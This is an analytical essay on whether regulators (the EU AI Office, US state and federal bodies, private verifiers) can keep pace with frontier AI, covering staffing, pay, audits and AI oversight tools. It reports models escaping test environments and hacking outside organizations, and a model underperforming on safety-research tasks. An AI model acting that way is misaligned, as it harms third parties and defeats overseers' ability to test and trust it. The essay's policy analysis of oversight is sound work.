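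Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, so it needs another way to make developers comply. The NRC and the FAA would have little need for a fine that size because they can withhold approval, and a company that cannot operate its reactor or sell its aircraft is already losing money.

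The rules leave many decisions to the companies. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that under the EU's Code of Practice, which 24 developers have signed, each developer chooses the safety measures it considers "appropriate" and justifies the choice. This helps keep the rules applicable as the technology changes. But an official who thinks a safeguard is inadequate has to win the argument against the people who built the model, much as bank examiners had to dispute risk models with the banks that designed them. The 60 outside experts on the scientific panel should help, but according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began.

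### The summer breaches

The AI Office already faced a difficult case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said its own models had attacked three organizations during testing. A trade group for small technology firms complained in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that Europe's response to the first breach "has been silence".

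The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

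This is not especially slow compared with other regulators. The SEC took seven and a half months to ask Bear Stearns about subprime mortgages, while the Commission took about two months to use a power it had only just received. But the AI Act may not cover these breaches, because it exempts research and both happened during testing, before the models would have reached customers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks, but lawyers have questioned whether the law extends that far. If it doesn't, the AI Office will have staff and the power to impose fines, but no authority over the testing stage, when these failures occurred.

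### California and New York

Two American states have their own laws on frontier developers. California's took effect in January 2026. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. New York's attorney general will enforce the law.

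*Regulating AI Agents* points out that both laws apply to large developers, whereas the EU's heavier duties depend on the features of each model. Regulating by developer should keep the states' caseload manageable, because a company that releases six models in a year still counts as one company. But a smaller firm could build a dangerous agent without falling under either law.

The states may struggle to find people who can judge what developers tell them. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes how California handled an earlier, much easier task. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. The department polled officials with two emails, then reported that there were none. Yet the state's unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score applicants for likely fraud,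 and its health insurance exchange was using automated tools to help determine eligibility. If a state cannot find the AI systems in its own offices, it will probably have trouble telling whether a developer has left something out of an incident report.

### Has the AI Office kept up?

Of these bodies, the AI Office has the staffing that is easiest to compare with its workload, because its staff numbers go back two years and EU law defines which models need the most attention. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff in December 2024. The office had 125 by late 2025 and more than 140 by mid-2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

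Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above the EU's computing threshold implies growth of nearly 60% a year, or a factor of about 2.16 over the 20 months from December 2024 to August 2026. If all 38 recruits came on top of the 140 and had started by August, the staff grew from 85 to 178, a factor of 2.09. If each person reviews as much as before, coverage was then about 97% of its starting level (2.09 ÷ 2.16), or about 76% without the recruits. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* puts the planned expansion at 53 people, which would raise coverage to about 105%, though some of them would run a regulatory sandbox.

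The office may have grown about as fast as the models it oversees, which few of the older agencies managed, but most of its 140 staff do not supervise frontier models. The safety unit, which does, had just over 40 people in mid-2026, when the same forecast implies about 55 models above the threshold, or less than one person per model. The ratio is higher when counted by company, at more than one and a half people for each developer that has signed the Code of Practice.

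Thorough tests also require increasing amounts of computing power. The British institute reported in March 2026 that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them more computing power. A test that was good enough for last year's model may therefore miss what this year's can do. *Regulating AI Agents* finds it unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power for such tests. The Office's legal duties have also expanded to include enforcing rules on many products that developers build from their own models and on AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

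Finally, the office grew quickly from a small base, and sustaining that rate becomes harder each year. To keep pace with the forecast, it would need about 280 people by August 2027 and 450 a year later. The published proposals are more modest. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Growing from 40 to 160 in four years would require an increase of about 41% a year. If the number of models grew by nearly 60% a year over the same period, the number of staff per model would fall by more than a third, unless the EU raised the threshold as the frontier advanced.

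### Pay and hiring

Bodies that have money for new staff still have to persuade people to come. *Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for technical roles, mostly senior ones, in US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | $200,000–340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

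The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. No government is likely to match that pay. But the British institute and the AI Office are both public bodies looking for the same people, and the lowest salary at the institute is above the highest at the AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people moved from Brussels to the British institute in 2025. The British government had freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, while the AI Office has to follow the Commission's slow recruitment procedures and faces pressure to balance its appointments among member states.

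At the end of September 2026, the American centre's careers page stated that none of its six teams was hiring. The centre accepts only US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies. Staff who handle classified intelligence also need a security clearance, which can take months. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department, which includes the centre, had laid off several hundred employees in October 2025, some of them at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals.

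In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a national AI laboratory. An outside organization runs this kind of laboratory under a long-term government contract, so the laboratory doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales. The nuclear weapons laboratories have worked this way for decades.

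### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a procedural rule had capped the amount at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

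At $20 million the centre would still have less than a quarter of the British institute's budget, and at $100 million it would have slightly more than the institute. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The FAA had the same trouble working out what it needed to oversee Boeing, even though it had been certifying aircraft for decades.

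The bill might help more by settling the centre's status in law. The president and the commerce secretary currently set its duties by instruction and can change them at will. A larger draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. That draft lost Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws. If Congress does not pass the smaller bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

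### Before or after the next shock

Advocates of greater government capacity disagree about when the government can build it. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding the government's expertise has to start now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects capacity to grow in bursts. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and politicians suddenly want to strengthen the centre.

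The history of other regulators mostly supports Bullock's prediction, since they introduced bank stress tests only after a financial crisis and put inspectors at every nuclear plant only after a reactor accident. But it also supports starting early. The 2009 stress tests and the emergency examinations in Dallas both relied on experienced staff borrowed from other work. No government has a similar reserve of people who know how to evaluate frontier models, so if funding came only after an accident, it would take a year or more to get testers working.

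Events in the summer of 2026 also cast some doubt on whether shocks reliably increase regulatory capacity. By the end of July, it was public that AI agents had hacked four organizations. Two months later, the American centre still had no permanent head and no vacancies. President Trump responded in September by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. However, the breaches may have done too little visible harm to be the kind of shock Bullock has in mind.

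Supporters of the move toward the White House think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. The centre's role in the Mythos decision lends some weight to the supporters' case, because a testing body protects no one if nobody consults it, however independent it is. But the critics' worry would be easier to dismiss if the centre were still publishing its results. The NRC's inspectors answer to an agency that also wants reactors built, but outsiders can read many of their reports.

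At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI. In February 2026, several of them told a parliamentary committee that their main constraint was resources, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They thought equality law already covered most discrimination by AI systems. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces that law, and its budget has been fixed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut.

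The AI Security Institute receives nearly four times as much funding as the equality regulator. Moving a tenth of that money to the regulator would increase its budget by 39%, and might well do more for people wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm. But it would do little about a model that can break into other companies' computers, because the regulator deals with how organizations use AI and has no power to stop a product before it goes on sale.

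## Outside auditors and AI tools as ways to stretch oversight

A government that can't hire AI specialists as fast as the industry grows can have private firms do some of the checking, or give its own staff AI tools so that each person gets through more work. How well private checking works depends heavily on who picks the auditor, who pays it, what it may see, who checks its work, and what happens when it objects. Such details mattered in Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them.

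### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording to disclosures that summer by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

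Each company promised four layers of checks. It will run internal controls to detect dangerous abilities and stop its models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check again. A committee of independent directors will receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord has no legal force, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

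The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance, but there is no date by which an auditor must finish an audit.

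The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, and those standards will be their own. The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which reveals little if the company designed the controls to do too little. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, asks who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair because under the accord only the company's own directors check the auditors.

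### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic went further than the accord in one respect when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They would examine Anthropic's training process and the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

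Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it is not independent, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By contrast, the NRC discourages its resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees.

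The staffing objection holds up, since METR has about 30 employees and a team of five at each of the accord's six companies would use all of them. The comparison with banks is also weaker than it seems. Banks can't remove their supervisors, and even so, examiners at large banks were often reluctant to press for changes before 2008. But people who watch a model's training can notice things that a tester who gets only the finished model cannot, and no government tester in the United States has a right to observe training.

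*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk. Both complaints probably arise because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and most of those who do learned at the AI companies or in the small research community around them.

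Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. But brokers have to belong to FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. The peer inspectors of nuclear plants likewise had the backing of a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

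### Verifiers with a licence

Two proposals in Congress would give outside auditors legal backing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, and in July introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. Both rely on "independent verification organisations", private firms that the Commerce Department would license to assess AI developers. The nonprofit Fathom, which takes no money from AI companies, developed and promoted this approach.

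The June draft would make every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue hire a licensed verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the verifier would audit the company twice a year and whenever the head of the government's AI testing centre asked. The verifier would judge whether the company obeyed the law and also whether its safety plan was good enough, a judgment the accord doesn't call for.

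Under the July bill, every large developer would hire an auditor to confirm that it follows its own published safety plan. The largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is adequate. PolicyRisk puts the thresholds for this group at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

The bill handles access and reporting fairly well. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, verifiers could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to describe any material limits on what they saw. They would cover models that a company uses only internally. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, whereas Boeing's designees had to take their doubts to Boeing first. Developers could not make an auditor's pay depend on the findings.

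But the company would still choose its verifier, and could hire a more lenient one next time. The main protection against this is the licence. Under the June draft, a verifier could lose it for a serious lack of independence or for using obsolete methods. The second ground is unusual and useful, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

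A verifier would have few ways to force a company to change. It could recommend corrections, but Transformer notes that the June draft would not require the company to make them. It could also refer violations to the attorney general, and would have to if a catastrophe were imminent. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the July bill, says the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents that kind of danger. A company could therefore receive a critical report every six months and carry on, much as Silicon Valley Bank did while its supervisors' findings accumulated.

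The June draft would also protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, few firms might take the job, since one accident could bankrupt them. But an AI verifier with full immunity would have one less reason to be careful than an accounting firm, which investors can sue for approving false accounts.

Under the bill, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, companies could go without a verifier for about 18 months after the bill became law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since two House committees received the bill on 23 July, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Illinois legislators moved faster and passed a bill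 in 2026 that requires outside audits of frontier developers.

### Europe's evaluators and a market for regulators

The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators. Developers include the evaluators' results, along with outside reviews of the model's security, in the report they give the AI Office on each model, according to *AI Audits*, a memo that compares the code with American state bills. Developers pick the evaluators, and can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they search and find nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it removes the outside check when evaluators are scarcest.

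Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would delegate much more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that compete to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules. Clients' fees would fund the private regulators, so they could offer market salaries and invest in new ways of testing. Government staff would only need to judge whether each regulator was achieving the required results.

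Companies could pick the most lenient regulator, as the mortgage lender Countrywide seems to have done before 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licence of any regulator that lets standards slip. This could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It would work badly for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because officials would have no failures to compare until the first one occurred.

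| | White House Accord | Verifiers in the US proposals | EU Code of Practice | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | The company | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The company, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| What the checker can see | Left to the company | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Enough to test the model | Whatever its own rules require |
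| Who checks the checker | The company's directors | Commerce Department | AI Office | The licensing government |
| What an objection leads to | Directors should see that the company fixes the problem | A report to the government and possible referral to prosecutors | The AI Office can order changes | The regulator's rules bind the company |

In all four schemes, the company picks and pays its auditor. Tech Policy Press cites the risk of this arrangement at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board, funded mainly by fees on listed companies, to inspect audit firms.

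The American proposals could go further at little cost. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would let the testing centre charge developers fees and keep them in a separate fund. If the centre used that fund to pay the verifiers and assigned them to companies itself, it would copy two of the four changes that the researchers made in Gujarat. Repeating a sample of the verifiers' tests would add a third. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, though, because a handful of verifiers would soon know all the companies well.

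### How much capacity private checking adds

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also offer higher salaries than the government, as METR already does. If all six of the accord's companies needed a verifier, officials would receive as few as 12 reports a year, which a small office could read closely.

Private audit firms would recruit from the same few specialists as governments do, at least at first, so some of the capacity they added would be taken from public bodies. Officials who only read reports also gradually lose the ability to tell good ones from bad ones, as FAA engineers did when they handed the review of whole aircraft systems to Boeing's designees.

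*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a division of labour based on nine auditing regimes in other industries. Public bodies would take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit companies' security and management, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. This would keep expertise inside government, but Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work, far more than the EU AI Office has in its safety unit.

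### What AI tools do for overseers now

Some overseers hope that AI tools will make up for missing staff, as the NRC does with its licensing reviews.

Running evaluations is probably the easiest job to automate. A tester writes a set of tasks once, and software then gives them to each new model and scores the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute distributes a free program for this called Inspect. In more elaborate tests, one AI model tries thousands of ways to get around another's safeguards.

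Language models can also read filings, comparing a company's incident report with its safety plan or finding what has changed between two versions of a long document. The European Central Bank uses a tool called Heimdall to read questionnaires from people nominated to run banks and flag answers that need a closer look. Software that spots anomalies is older. By 2013, the SEC's MIDAS system was helping staff find sudden price jumps.

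The FDA introduced an AI tool called Elsa in June 2025. It summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps to choose which factories to inspect. The next month, FDA employees told CNN that its answers sometimes cited studies that didn't exist, so they had to check what it produced. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reviewer who has to verify every answer saves less time than the tool's speed suggests.

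### Productivity that grows with the technology

If the number of models above the EU's threshold grows by 60% a year and an overseer adds 10% more staff, each person has to review about 45% more models every year to keep up (1.60 ÷ 1.10). Ordinary productivity gains in office work are far smaller than that. But AI tools improve along with the models they help check, so the progress that adds to the overseer's workload also makes its staff faster. Drug and nuclear regulators had no comparable help from the products they reviewed.

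However, the work that the tools can't do limits the gain. Suppose a review takes 100 hours and AI can take over 70 of them. Each person could then do about 3.3 times as many reviews (100 ÷ 30). If the review workload grows 45% a year, it would use up that gain in a little over three years. If AI could take over only half of the hours, the gain would last less than two years.

These proportions are invented, and the share that AI can do will probably rise. The result is also much better if the workload depends on the number of companies, which is growing slowly, rather than the number of models. An overseer of six developers could use a threefold gain to examine each one more thoroughly.

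Companies can use the same tools to make more work for regulators. A developer's model can write a 500-page safety report as easily as a 50-page one, and can draft a detailed reply to every question an official asks. If an agency reads ten times faster but receives ten times as much text, the reading takes just as long as before.

### Weaker tools, borrowed tools and shared mistakes

Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so an overseer that buys its AI tools will usually be working with weaker models than the ones it most needs to understand. This gap matters less for checking records, because finding a flaw in a piece of work is often easier than producing the work, but it matters more if the stronger model can hide what it is doing. A law could require developers to lend overseers their best internal models, although overseers would then depend even more on the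 companies.

That dependence creates its own risks. Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude, which created no conflict because the FDA doesn't regulate Anthropic. The SEC bought MIDAS from a high-frequency trading firm and got a good system quickly, but MIDAS only collected and sorted data. An AI regulator that used Claude to assess Anthropic's safety plan would be relying on Anthropic's own product for a judgement about Anthropic. The supplier could also raise its price, change the model or learn from an agency's questions what the agency was investigating. An agency could avoid these problems by running a freely downloadable model such as GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but that model would be weaker.

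Using one company's model to check another's removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different models can still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models improved. Comparing banks' estimates in the stress tests had the same weakness. Test questions written by people, or by much simpler software, would help catch mistakes that all the models miss.

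A tool may also perform below its ability on some tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model performed worse on tasks framed as safety research. An agency could look for this by mixing in tasks with known answers, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. The checks would use some of the staff time the tool was supposed to save.

Human judgement is likely to remain the slowest part of oversight. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company that loses money from the decision will want an official to defend it, possibly in court. An AI model could have drafted the supervisors' unfinished memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank in minutes, but the supervisors would still have needed lawyers, officials in Washington and the California regulator to agree to it.
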